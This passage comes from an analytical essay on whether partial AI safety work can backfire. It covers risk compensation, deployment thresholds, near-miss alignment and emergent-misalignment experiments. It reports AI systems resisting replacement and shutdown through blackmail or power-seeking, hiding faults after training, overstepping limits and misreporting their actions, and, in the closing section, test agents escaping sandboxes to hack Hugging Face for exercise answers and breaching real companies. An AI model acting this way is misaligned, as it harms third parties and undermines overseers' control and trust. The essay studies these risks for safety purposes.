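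This calculation depends heavily on the rewrites failing independently of each other. Suppose the only doubt is whether the AI's method of checking its rewrites is sound. If there is a 40% chance that it is, and a sound method never fails, the AI has a 40% chance of keeping its goals whether it rewrites itself ten times or a billion times. The risk from each rewrite could also shrink as the AI gets better at preserving its goals. If the first rewrite has a 1% chance of failure and each later one has half the chance of the one before, the total risk never exceeds 2%.

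Correcting mistakes would help too, but an AI whose goals had changed might not want to change them back. People would have to notice the change and still be able to correct it.

Developers today train a new model, test it, release it, and start on the next one, rather than letting one model rewrite itself a billion times. Over 20 generations, a 10% chance of serious failure in each gives about an 88% chance of at least one, while a 1% chance in each gives about 18%. With so few generations, it is well worth making each one moderately safer.

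But AI systems are beginning to take part in their own training. In *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote its own safety exercises, graded its own answers, and was then trained on the results. If developers repeated this many times, the failures would probably not be independent, because the model would have the same blind spots when grading answers as when writing exercises. That could make the total risk lower than Yudkowsky's formula implies, but it would make the mistakes harder to catch.

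### Where on the curve are we?

Even without a sharp threshold, the same piece of work can be worth much more in one situation than in another. Suppose the work doubles the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If the chance of success starts at 50%, the odds go from 1:1 to 2:1 and the chance rises to 67%. If it starts at 1%, the odds go from 1:99 to 2:99 and the chance rises only to about 2%.

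| Chance of success before | After doubling the odds | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |

If each unit of safety work raises the odds of success by the same proportion, the probability of success follows an S-shaped curve as effort increases, and effort helps most in the steep middle. A weak group will come nowhere near doubling the odds, and when success is unlikely to begin with, a side effect can more easily cancel the group's small benefit.

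In 2022, Yudkowsky announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy, in a post that was partly a joke. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to that post, summarises his view that humanity is very likely doomed and that the right response is to maximise the log odds of survival by aiming for a dignified death. On a log-odds scale, every doubling of the odds counts equally, so going from 1% to 2% is worth about as much as going from 50% to 67%.

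Aiming to maximise the log odds of survival can encourage people who would otherwise give up because their work barely changes the chance of survival. But it would be a strange final goal. Suppose one plan guarantees a 1% chance of survival, and another is equally likely to leave us with 0.2% or 2%. The second plan gives a better chance on average, 1.1%, but its average log odds correspond to only about 0.64%, so someone maximising log odds would choose the first. Defenders can reply that we expect many more chances to improve our position, and that a gambler who plans to keep playing is right not to stake everything on one bet.

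The reply to Yudkowsky accepted for the sake of argument that we should maximise the log odds, but objected that "dying with dignity" was a depressing way to do it. It recommended "playing to your outs" instead. In card games, an out is a card that would still let a losing player win. The risk is that people make too many optimistic assumptions. A plan that requires three independent things to be true, each with a 20% chance, has a 0.8% chance of working. Someone who assumes all three may waste money on the plan or do something desperate that makes matters worse.

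Karnofsky has been more hopeful. On a view like his, systems of roughly human ability may be fairly easy to align, and nobody knows enough to rule this out. Simple measures, such as having one AI watch another or paying people to search for failures, might work well enough without a major breakthrough. Safe systems could then help people deal with more powerful ones, and the world could survive even if it handled AI carelessly.

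This hope could fail if AI becomes far more capable than people before they have had time to use the safer systems, or if a few dangerous systems can do irreparable damage even when safe ones outnumber them. But someone who takes it seriously has good reason to value small improvements, including dull ones like better testing. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's pessimism should expect most weak projects to achieve very little, though a failed attempt can still have some value if it shows others why an approach doesn't work.

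### Not knowing which kind of problem it is

Most people should be unsure whether AI safety is a threshold problem, in which a method does nothing until it is complete, or a graded one, in which every improvement helps. Suppose a group gives the threshold view a 70% chance and the graded view 30%. It can patch known faults or look for a complete solution. Patching would lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points if the problem is graded and not at all if it is a threshold problem. The search for a complete solution has a 1% chance of success, and success would lower the risk by 10 percentage points on either view.

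Patching lowers the risk by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 points on average, and the search lowers it by 0.01 × 10 = 0.10 points. The group should therefore patch, even though it thinks patching will probably be useless. It should switch to the search only if it becomes more than 80% confident that there is a threshold. At 95% confidence, patching would lower the risk by only 0.025 points on average, a quarter as much as the search but still more than doing nothing.

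That assumes patching does no harm when it doesn't help. If patches made people feel safe enough to deploy a system they would otherwise have held back, and this raised the risk in the threshold case by a little over 0.2 points, the original 0.15-point benefit would disappear.

A threshold also matters less when nobody knows where it is. Suppose a complete solution needs between 1 and 100 good papers, every number is equally likely, and the field will produce 50 anyway. One more paper then has a 1% chance of completing the solution, so the problem looks graded to a researcher deciding whether to write it. But if researchers knew that a solution needed at least 80 papers, one more would achieve nothing unless many others followed.

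This is a good reason not to dismiss partial work just because the final solution has to be complete. But it only applies to work that brings the solution closer, and work on the wrong target doesn't do that.

### When nearly right is worse than completely wrong

Partial success could also be worse than failure. An AI that only wanted to make paperclips might kill everybody for the raw materials, but it would have no reason to fill the universe with suffering. An AI that cared about conscious minds but misunderstood something important about them might create enormous numbers of minds and treat them horribly. The second AI is a near miss, meaning that its goals are close to the intended ones but wrong in a way that matters.

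In the 2021 discussion that MichaelStJules started about whether safety work reduces the risk of astronomical suffering, the commenter steve2152 compared building an AI to throwing a dart. Hitting the bullseye gives people what they want. Some other parts of the board have very negative scores, because they represent futures full of suffering. A dart that misses the board altogether scores zero, like the paperclip maker. (The discussion was about suffering. Somebody who also cares about extinction would give a missed board a large negative score.)

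A beginner who always misses the board can therefore do worse after a little practice. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which extinction costs 100 units and a near miss costs 1,000:

| Outcome | Loss if it happens | Chance without the safety work | Chance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 100 | 80% | 60% |
| Near miss with astronomical suffering | 1,000 | 2% | 5% |
| Good outcome | 0 | 18% | 35% |
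| Expected loss | | 100 | 110 |

The work almost doubles the chance of a good outcome, but it can still do more harm than good if the suffering in a near miss is bad enough compared with extinction. The work is worth doing if a near miss is less than about 6.7 times as bad as extinction. For someone who counts only suffering, and so gives extinction no weight, it is clearly harmful.

steve2152 replied that nearly every developer will hit the board anyway. Everybody who builds an AI wants it to do what they intend, and they will try the obvious methods without any help from charities. These methods will be good enough to produce goals that are weirdly and vaguely related to the intended ones, but not good enough to get them right. If this is so, better aim mostly moves the dart from the bad parts of the board towards the bullseye. Safety work would then reduce suffering as well as the risk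 of extinction.

He declared a conflict of interest and admitted that his argument depended on the kind of AI he expected. A different kind might by default learn a random goal, such as wanting everything in its field of view to be white, even after its developers had made a reasonable effort.

MichaelStJules wasn't convinced that bringing an AI's goals closer to the right ones would help, even if they were already roughly right. He saw no clear line between vaguely right goals and completely wrong ones, so if improving the goals is dangerous at some point, it might also be dangerous when they are nearly right. An AI that cared more about conscious beings might create astronomical numbers of them, and conflicts with other powerful agents could then cause more suffering. He also worried about value learning, in which an AI works out what people want by observing them. An AI with a detailed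 idea of what people value also has a detailed idea of what they would hate, and a mistake might lead it to pursue that.

Another commenter, kokotajlod, agreed that this made value learning riskier, but said many other factors were involved. He pointed to hyperexistential separation, a proposal to design an AI so that no small mistake could make it aim for something worse than extinction. That might mean deliberately leaving out some of what people value.

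steve2152 saw this as a reason to do safety research, which could show that trying to give an AI the whole of human values is too dangerous. Researchers might then recommend building systems that accept correction, or studying what an AI has learned without letting it act. MichaelStJules answered that other people may use published work on value learning even if safety researchers later decide against that approach.

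steve2152 and MichaelStJules agreed that some safety research is harmless but disagreed about how much. steve2152 thought most technical safety work was positive or at least harmless under any plausible set of values, while MichaelStJules thought most of it involved a real trade-off. I find steve2152 more persuasive about work such as checking for reversed signs, which makes near misses less likely. MichaelStJules's concern is much stronger when a weak group helps an AI understand human values but can't make sure the AI pursues them.

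Experiments with current language models give his concern some support. In 2025 Betley and others trained a model to write insecure computer code without telling the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice, a result known as emergent misalignment. Its behaviour became recognisably bad rather than random, as if the dart had hit one of the negative parts of the board. The experiment doesn't show whether a much more powerful AI would cause suffering on a vast scale, but it suggests that training an AI to understand good behaviour doesn't keep it far from bad behaviour.

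The same result is also encouraging, because if bad habits spread from one area to another, good ones might too. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats this as minor good news because it could make fairly weak AIs more useful than the two had expected. But they doubt that a model's idea of goodness matches the real thing closely enough for a superintelligence to pursue, and a model can have an idea of goodness without being driven by it.

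### What partial training does to current models

Zhang and colleagues found that good behaviour can spread surprisingly far beyond the situations a model is trained on. They wrote a document describing how a model should behave, and the model used it to produce 14,274 single-message exercises about moral dilemmas. They trained the model on these exercises, then tested it on multi-step tasks that required tools, which the exercises had not covered.

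| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out harmful requests with tools (score out of 100) | 22.6 | 14.8 |
| Blackmail, leaks or lethal action by an email assistant facing replacement | 79.1% | 3.8% |
| Pursuing power-seeking aims such as avoiding shutdown | 56.6% | 19.7% |

Training that covered only part of the problem produced these large improvements, and the model remained about as good at harmless tasks. The results fit the graded view much better than the threshold view. But they are results on tests, and an email assistant that takes a drastic step 3.8% of the time isn't safe to put in charge of anything important.

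Using only half of the training method was better than no training on some tests and worse on another. When the researchers rewarded the model only for following the general document, without the specific marking criteria for each exercise, its score for carrying out harmful requests rose to 26.7, worse than with no training, but its rate of power-seeking fell to 43.4%. Rewarding it only for meeting the specific criteria cut the harmful-request score to 16.1 but did little to reduce blackmail and the other drastic steps.

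*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that safety training can make a model less safe. It cites a test involving account deletion, in which a model trained to resist attacks was less safe than the original. One such case shows that safety training can hurt, but not how often it does. The paper also argues that if a model can't tell from its input what the user wants and has authorised, no amount of training on its responses will teach it to stay within its authority, and it will only learn to react to superficial signs.

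Safety may also be harder to extend to new tasks than ability is. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained AI agents to copy either a teacher that worked safely or one that ignored safety. The agents included a neural network flying a simulated drone and a language model handling customer records. The agents copied both teachers about equally well on tasks they had practised, but had much more trouble copying the safe one on new tasks.

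According to the researchers, this happens because the safe way to do a task can change sharply when the task changes slightly. A drone sent a few metres further left can fly almost the same route if nothing is in the way, but may need a completely different one if that route now crosses a dangerous area. The researchers proved a version of this for a simple class of control systems. A method that makes an AI safe on half its tasks may therefore improve safety on the other half less than its developers expect, even though the AI's ability carries over to those tasks fairly well.

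Early safety training can keep a model from learning harmful behavior in later training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and repeats what earns a reward, so it can't learn to repeat a harmful trick that it never tries. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports that two models without safety training learned harmful exploits in an environment that rewarded them, while safety-trained models of the same size showed little or no harmful exploitation. But the direction of the effect depended on the environment's design, so developers can't rely on this benefit everywhere.

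Partial training can hide a fault. Dubiński and colleagues tested several ways of preventing emergent misalignment. They mixed bad examples with harmless ones, or trained the model on harmless examples afterwards, then asked it some questions that resembled the bad examples and some that didn't. In one experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes containing poison and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The model gave no harmful answers when someone said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when they said they were bored on a fishing trip.

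| Training | Harmful answers to ordinary questions | Harmful answers when the prompt resembled the bad examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with harmless conversations | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 harmless conversations | Close to 0% | 0.41% |

Mixing in harmless examples mostly hid the problem when the model was asked ordinary questions. Training on harmless conversations afterwards came much closer to removing it, but the model still gave some harmful answers, while the original model had given none. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern from other work, in which standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in conversation but not when carrying out tasks.

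Another fix, inoculation prompting, tells the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable or expected, so that it doesn't learn to behave that way in general. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on a model that had learned to identify with Hitler when a question used a particular format. The fix lowered the rate of harmful answers to questions in that format from 11% to 6%, but repeating the instruction from training raised it to 13%. If these were the only two situations and the untreated model stayed at 11% with or without the instruction, the fix would reduce harmful answers overall unless the instruction appeared in more than about 71% of conversations. But an attacker who knew the instruction could include it every time.

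Dubiński and colleagues think all these fixes may still be worth using, since they often remove the fault from ordinary conversations and make it rarer elsewhere. Their condition is that developers understand that a model can pass the standard tests and still be misaligned.

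## Can safety work lead developers to take more risk?

In the earlier calculations, safety work lowered the chance of failure, F, without changing the chance of deployment, D. But a company that learns its system is safer may be more willing to release it. Taking more risk because a safety measure makes an activity safer, or makes it seem safer, is called risk compensation.

Suppose safety work lowers F by d and raises D by e. The risk goes from D × F to (D + e) × (F − d), which is lower only if

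e / D < d / (F − d)

In the worked example, D was 0.5, F was 0.4 and the mediocre method cut F by 0.04, to 0.36. The right-hand side is therefore 0.04 / 0.36, or about 0.11. If the method also makes deployment 11% more likely, raising D from 0.5 to about 0.556, the increase cancels the gain.

A better method leaves more room for the developer to respond:

| Cut in F, starting from 0.40 | Rise in D that cancels the benefit | D at that point |
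|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.6% | 0.513 |
| 0.04 | 11% | 0.556 |
| 0.10 | 33% | 0.667 |
| 0.20 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.30 | 300% | Impossible |

D can't go above 1, so a method that brings F below 0.20 lowers the risk no matter how much D rises in response. A weaker method that leaves F above 0.20 can increase the risk if D rises enough. But D can't rise much if the developer was already almost certain to deploy.

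The condition does not count any benefits from the extra deployments. Someone who expects AI to bring great benefits might accept more risk to get them, but could then no longer justify the safety work by saying that it makes people safer.

### Evidence from drivers

The best-known evidence on risk compensation comes from research on car safety. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman studied rules requiring American carmakers to fit safety devices such as seat belts. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without the devices. On that estimate, drivers would have to take 20% more risk to cancel the benefit.

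Peltzman concluded that the offset was virtually complete and that the rules had not reduced road deaths. He attributed this partly to buyers who would have wanted some of the equipment anyway, and otherwise to riskier driving. His figures over time suggested that the rules had saved some people inside cars but increased pedestrian deaths.

Alma Cohen and Liran Einav reached a more reassuring conclusion in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), finding no significant evidence that wearing seat belts made people drive more carelessly. Using data on how many people wore seat belts in each American state, they found that wearing them reduced total deaths, though by less than the government's road-safety agency had estimated. Their data suited the question better than Peltzman's, because he had to estimate how many people would have died without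 the rules by projecting earlier trends.

*Alignment Backfire* (2026), a paper about safety measures in language models, mentions a similar finding from youth ice hockey, where compulsory helmets were associated with more aggressive play. It also describes Gerald Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, which holds that people adjust their behaviour to keep risk at a target level. If developers did this, safety work would never lower the risk they perceived. Cohen and Einav's result is evidence against full compensation, at least among drivers.

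Developers might compensate more than drivers do, though. A driver who speeds may die in the crash, while a catastrophe caused by an AI company would mostly harm people outside the company. Drivers also have only a vague idea of how much a seat belt protects them, whereas a company that releases a system once it scores well enough on a test may respond to a tiny improvement if it lifts the score over the threshold.

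### Developers with a limit

A company's deployment threshold is the highest perceived risk at which it will release or run a system. Suppose the threshold is 30% and the company correctly believes its new system has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe. It keeps the system switched off, so the risk is zero. Then a weak safety group finds a method that lowers the chance of catastrophe to 28%. The company releases the system, and the risk rises from zero to 28%.

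The same method has a completely different effect on other companies:

| Developer | Risk without the method | Risk with it |
|---|---|---|
| Careful: deploys only below 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Half-careful: deploys below 30% | 0% | 28% |
| Ignores safety: always deploys | 40% | 28% |

A developer that ignores safety altogether has no threshold to cross. It was going to release the system anyway, so anything that makes the system safer is a gain. The objection from risk compensation is therefore at its strongest against half-careful developers. (The factory owner who stores more solvent once the sprinklers are in must have been slightly worried about fire before.)

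If we don't know which kind of developer will use the method, we have to weigh a 28-point increase in risk against a 12-point reduction. On average, the method does more harm than good if there are more than three half-careful developers in this position for every seven that ignore safety. But most small improvements won't push a developer across its threshold. If the method had lowered the risk from 25% to 13%, the half-careful company would have deployed either way, and the method would only have helped.

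If the developer's threshold is unknown and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%, the chance of deployment is 1 − F, and the risk is F × (1 − F).

| Chance of failure before and after safety work | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 9% | 16% |
| 70% to 60% | 21% | 24% |
| 50% to 40% | 25% | 24% |
| 30% to 20% | 21% | 16% |

Safety work raises the overall risk while the system is very likely to fail, because it mostly makes developers more willing to release a system that is still likely to fail. Once the chance of failure is below 50%, further safety work lowers the risk. This turning point would be lower if developers were more careful. If their thresholds for an acceptable chance of failure were spread evenly between 0 and 20%, the turning point would be a 10% chance of failure, and the overall risk would never exceed 5%.

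*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) uses the term "dangerous valley" for systems that are safe enough for the developer to want to release but too dangerous for everybody else. Developers don't release very unsafe systems, and very safe ones do little harm. The valley exists because the developer doesn't bear all the harm.

Suppose a company would gain 30 units from releasing a system and lose 100 in a catastrophe. It will release the system when the chance of catastrophe is below 30%. Society, including the company, would gain 50 and lose 1,000, so the release is worthwhile for society only when that chance is below 5%. At 28%, the company's expected gain is 2 units, while society's expected loss is 230.

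Crossing the valley requires much better safety work. Guest and colleagues also suggest narrowing the valley, for instance by requiring developers to get a licence before they deploy a risky system. The government granting licences would probably care more than the developer about harm to others. Guest and colleagues also want governments and companies to protect powerful systems from theft, so that fewer reckless people can deploy them.

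The harm from the weak method in the threshold case also depends on what the company would have done without it. If the company would have reduced the risk to 29% on its own within a year, the weak method mainly moves the release up by a year. If the company would have waited for a thorough solution that cut the risk to 3%, the weak method adds 25 percentage points of risk.

*Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces a tool for modelling safety research, notes that risk compensation can happen without competition, though competition often makes it worse. Safety work may also have the opposite effect on some developers. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* raises the concern that cautious companies will adopt new safety methods and slow down while reckless ones carry on.

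### The doomed climber

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that safety work can do harm even if it makes systems safer and nobody misjudges the danger. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't stop her from falling eventually. She will break a few bones if she falls now but may die if she falls later, so it would be irresponsible to give her the chalk.

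Their argument about AI has four premises:

- A safety failure is certain to happen at some point. (They suggest counting an event as a failure if it directly kills 10,000 people or more.)
- The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
- If we provide safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
- We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things go worse.

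It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, and anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant has to decide which premise to give up. They don't extend the argument to every kind of safety. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous over time.

An optimist can deny that failure is certain. But in the philosophers' view, safety would still have to improve faster than the danger grows, because if disasters only become rarer, AI will be more powerful when the next one comes. They doubt that safety can improve that fast, because every safety measure depends on fallible people and equipment. Near-perfect safety also requires increasingly precise control, whereas a powerful system can do enormous damage without aiming at anything. More powerful AI could help with safety work, but if its ability to protect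 people and its ability to harm them stayed roughly equal, a brief lapse could still be disastrous.

Some optimists would accept that success is extremely unlikely and still think a small chance of avoiding catastrophe is worth pursuing, which is close to the usual defence of weak safety work. Cappelen and colleagues aren't convinced, because they expect AI's capacity for harm to grow faster than people's ability to direct AI toward good ends.

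Another reply is that we could limit the damage from a failure, as a net would if the climber fell. The philosophers answer that the same obstacles apply, and that undoing damage is often harder than preventing it. They also worry that such measures might make the timing of failures more variable, which can raise the expected harm even if the average date stays the same. Suppose the harm from a failure is the square of the number of years before it happens. A failure in year 10 does 100 units of harm. If the failure is equally likely to come in year 5 or year 15, the expected harm is (25 + 225) / 2 = 125 units. But they accept that handles fixed to the rock could be a good idea, since the climber could grab them on the way down as well as on the way up.

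Critics can also object that the argument looks only at the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack fifteen times deadlier but reduces total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000, so we should obviously save it. Cappelen and colleagues agree about the village, but reply that nobody can be sure that later AI disasters will happen whatever we do, and that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. Safety measures might also bring the final disaster forward if they make AI attractive to investors.

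A simple calculation shows how much depends on the first premise. Suppose that without safety work, failure is certain and causes one unit of harm. With safety work, the chance of failure falls to q, but a failure causes k times as much harm. The expected harm is then q × k, so the work helps when q × k is below 1.

| Chance of failure with safety work (q) | Harm compared with an earlier failure (k) | Expected harm |
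|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.1 times | 1.10 |
| 90% | 1.1 times | 0.99 |
| 90% | 1.5 times | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.5 times | 0.75 |
| 50% | 3 times | 1.50 |

If failure is certain, q is 1 and any increase in the harm from failure makes the safety work a mistake. If the work gives even a 10% chance of never failing, that harm can increase by 11% before the work becomes a mistake. This is the same break-even point as before, because the method in the worked example also removed a tenth of the chance of failure. A method that makes deployment more likely and failures worse has to reduce the chance of failure enough to offset both effects. If it cuts that chance by a tenth but makes deployment 6% more likely and failures 6% worse, expected harm rises by about 1%.

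k could be enormous. If a failure today would kill 10,000 people and a later one would kill all eight billion, k is 800,000, and no weak project could reduce the chance of failure enough to make up for that. But if the first failure would kill everybody anyway, a later one can't kill more people, and almost any reduction in the chance of failure is worth having, though Cappelen and colleagues point out that an AI might do something worse, such as torturing people forever. Their argument is therefore most worrying if an AI failure would do fairly little harm now but vastly more later.

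Even then, an early failure helps only if it prevents a later one. A climber with broken bones goes home, but AI companies may carry on after a small disaster, in which case the deaths it caused would not have prevented a larger one. The evidence from 2026 is mixed, since failures at OpenAI led to a precaution but didn't end the training. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. The pause followed incidents in which its test models had got into other organisations' systems online.

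Delay is also valuable in itself. If safety work postpones a catastrophe by ten years, billions of people live ten years longer. Comparing only the size of the two disasters leaves out this benefit.

### Seeming safe and being safe

In the threshold case, the company knew how dangerous its system was. Real companies have to estimate the danger, and they base their decisions on that estimate. Safety work can change the estimate much more, or much less, than it changes the actual risk, which determines the harm.

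Two hypothetical companies each deploy an AI system if they believe its risk is below 30%. The first judges its system's danger accurately until a safety group offers a fix that seems more effective than it is. The second underestimates the danger until a safety group tests its system.

| Situation | Perceived risk | Actual risk | Does the company deploy? | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First company, before the fix | 40% | 40% | No | 0% |
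| First company, after the fix | 28% | 39% | Yes | 39% |
| Second company, before the test | 20% | 40% | Yes | 40% |
| Second company, after the test | 35% | 40% | No | 0% |

The test doesn't make the second company's system any safer, and it still underestimates the danger, but it does far more good than the fix. A weak group that can find some of a system's faults may therefore be more useful than one that can partly repair them, as long as the company doesn't treat a system that passes the test as safe.

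People can easily be fooled about whether a fix has worked. Guest and colleagues describe a robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects but instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, and the people judging it thought it had succeeded. A fix can also mislead people by working on today's systems and then failing on more powerful ones.

For this reason they suggest that Microsoft may have helped the world by releasing its Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, without making it better behaved. Microsoft could apparently have made the chatbot's faults less blatant by training it on human feedback. The bad behaviour did little harm and made more people aware of alignment problems, whereas a polished chatbot might have reassured them about future systems that the same training couldn't control.

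Better performance can be reassuring too. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from earlier technological disasters to AI, warns against confusing reliability with safety. A system that recognises objects more accurately is more reliable, but it may also be better at surveillance.

Some critics think that safety teams inside AI companies mostly reassure outsiders. Remmelt (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, argues that a technical safety researcher who joins DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic should expect to do harm. One argument for this view is that AI companies need investors, customers, staff and the tolerance of governments. If these groups thought a company was dangerous, they could restrict it much more effectively than a safety team could make its systems safe, but they don't because the team makes the company look responsible.

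Defenders of safety teams can reply that few investors or regulators can judge a team's research well enough to notice if it became slightly better or worse, so an extra researcher could reduce the actual risk without changing how safe the company looks. A team that monitors dangerous capabilities might even alarm outsiders when alarm is warranted. Critics answer that such monitoring can also be good advertising, because it signals to customers that the company's systems are powerful enough to need it.

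The reply holds for a capable researcher who joins an existing team, but it is much less convincing for weak teams. If outsiders can't tell a weak team from a strong one, both reassure them equally, but the weak team reduces the danger less. This is less of a problem for a small independent group, at least until a company adopts the group's method and publicizes it.

Guest and colleagues propose several ways to keep perceived safety close to actual safety. Outside auditors could check systems, since they have less incentive than the developer to declare a system ready. Researchers could say plainly whether they expect a method to keep working as AI becomes more capable. Companies could also give customers access to a system without giving them a copy, so that the company can withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous. Guest and colleagues are confident that, with such precautions, alignment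 work can be very beneficial overall.

Weak regulation can also backfire, according to a mathematical model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025). In the model, one company builds a general AI system and another adapts it for a particular use. Suitable standards for both companies improve safety and performance there, compared with having no rules or regulating only one. Regulating only one could go wrong because the other might leave the safety work to it.

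Two tests of the same model in 2026 show how hard it can be to know the actual risk. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a new flagship model and told users they could delegate tasks to it with greater confidence. OpenAI had tested whether its models would exceed their authorisation when a task was difficult or impossible. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, did so 48% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

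The UK government's AI Security Institute found the opposite ranking in simulated cyberattacks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorised attack through a software supplier in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its limits and went ahead anyway.

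The institute had switched off OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. The two tests also covered different situations, so neither refutes the other. But a customer who had seen only OpenAI's result would have a reason to give Astra more freedom. The break-even condition applies to customers too. If a model oversteps its limits half as often, they cancel the benefit by giving it twice as many tasks in which overstepping would be equally harmful.

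### The release that OpenAI dropped

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had dropped the plan. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in internal tests the model sometimes carried on without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and failed to tell users accurately what it had done.

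The model had also become better at finishing complicated tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that it was less "lazy", meaning less likely to stop before finishing a task. Persistence makes an assistant more useful, unless it leads the assistant to break a rule it should obey. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to make a model push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted limits.

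Here, safety tests made OpenAI less willing to deploy. Like the second company's test in the table, they seem to have revealed a danger that OpenAI might otherwise have released. The decision also suggests that OpenAI has a threshold, even when competing fiercely with Anthropic, so it isn't an indifferent developer in the strict sense.

But a weak fix can lead a company to make a bad release precisely because the company has a threshold. Suppose OpenAI had been offered a quick training method that made GPT-6.1 Astra pass the tests but left it just as likely to overstep its limits elsewhere. Dubiński and colleagues showed that training can hide a fault in this way. OpenAI might then have released the model in October, and the method would have made the world more dangerous.

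OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, seven weeks after the news about GPT-6.1. InfoCity's report *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) says that OpenAI rated the new model's cybersecurity risk as "critical" and its biological and chemical risk as "high". It was the company's first public model to reach the "high" level for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI responded by expanding its monitoring and tightening its filters for dangerous requests.

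A supporter of safety work can say that the tests gave OpenAI seven weeks, which it used to strengthen its safeguards. Cappelen and colleagues could say that the safeguards led OpenAI to take more risk, since it went on to release a model with more dangerous abilities. Which view is right depends on what OpenAI would have done without the safeguards. If competition would have pushed it to release an equally powerful model anyway, the safeguards are a gain even if they are imperfect. If OpenAI went ahead only because it had the safeguards, they have to reduce the chance of a disaster by enough to offset the risk added by the release. No safeguard can do that if OpenAI would otherwise have kept the model switched off for good, although the release may still be worth the risk for other reasons.

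## Can safety work cause accidents or speed up dangerous AI?

Risk compensation requires somebody to decide to take more risk, but safety work can also do harm without such a decision, when a test causes an accident or a safety method makes AI more powerful.

### Tests that reached real systems

Testers measure how much damage an AI model could do as a hacker by giving it something to break into. They usually switch off the filters that stop customers from using the model this way, to measure what the model itself can do. In 2026, models in several of these tests attacked people and organisations unconnected to the tests.

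OpenAI had the most serious accident. In July its agents were doing a set of hacking exercises in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. They found a way online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the exercises. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data, and copied some private test material into a public dataset. In an update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents also got into four accounts on other online services.

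None of this improved the agents' scores. Most agents already had the right answer but had wrongly concluded that the marking system would also check how they had found it. Some of the exercises may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and those 198 made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed with each other.

In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents getting onto the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand what the agents were doing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked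 them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which excludes the warnings from May.

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had broken into three organisations. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with the firm that provided the test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that one model accessed several hundred rows of data in a real company's database. Another published a malicious software package, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. A third broke into a company's application and stopped when it identified the company as real.

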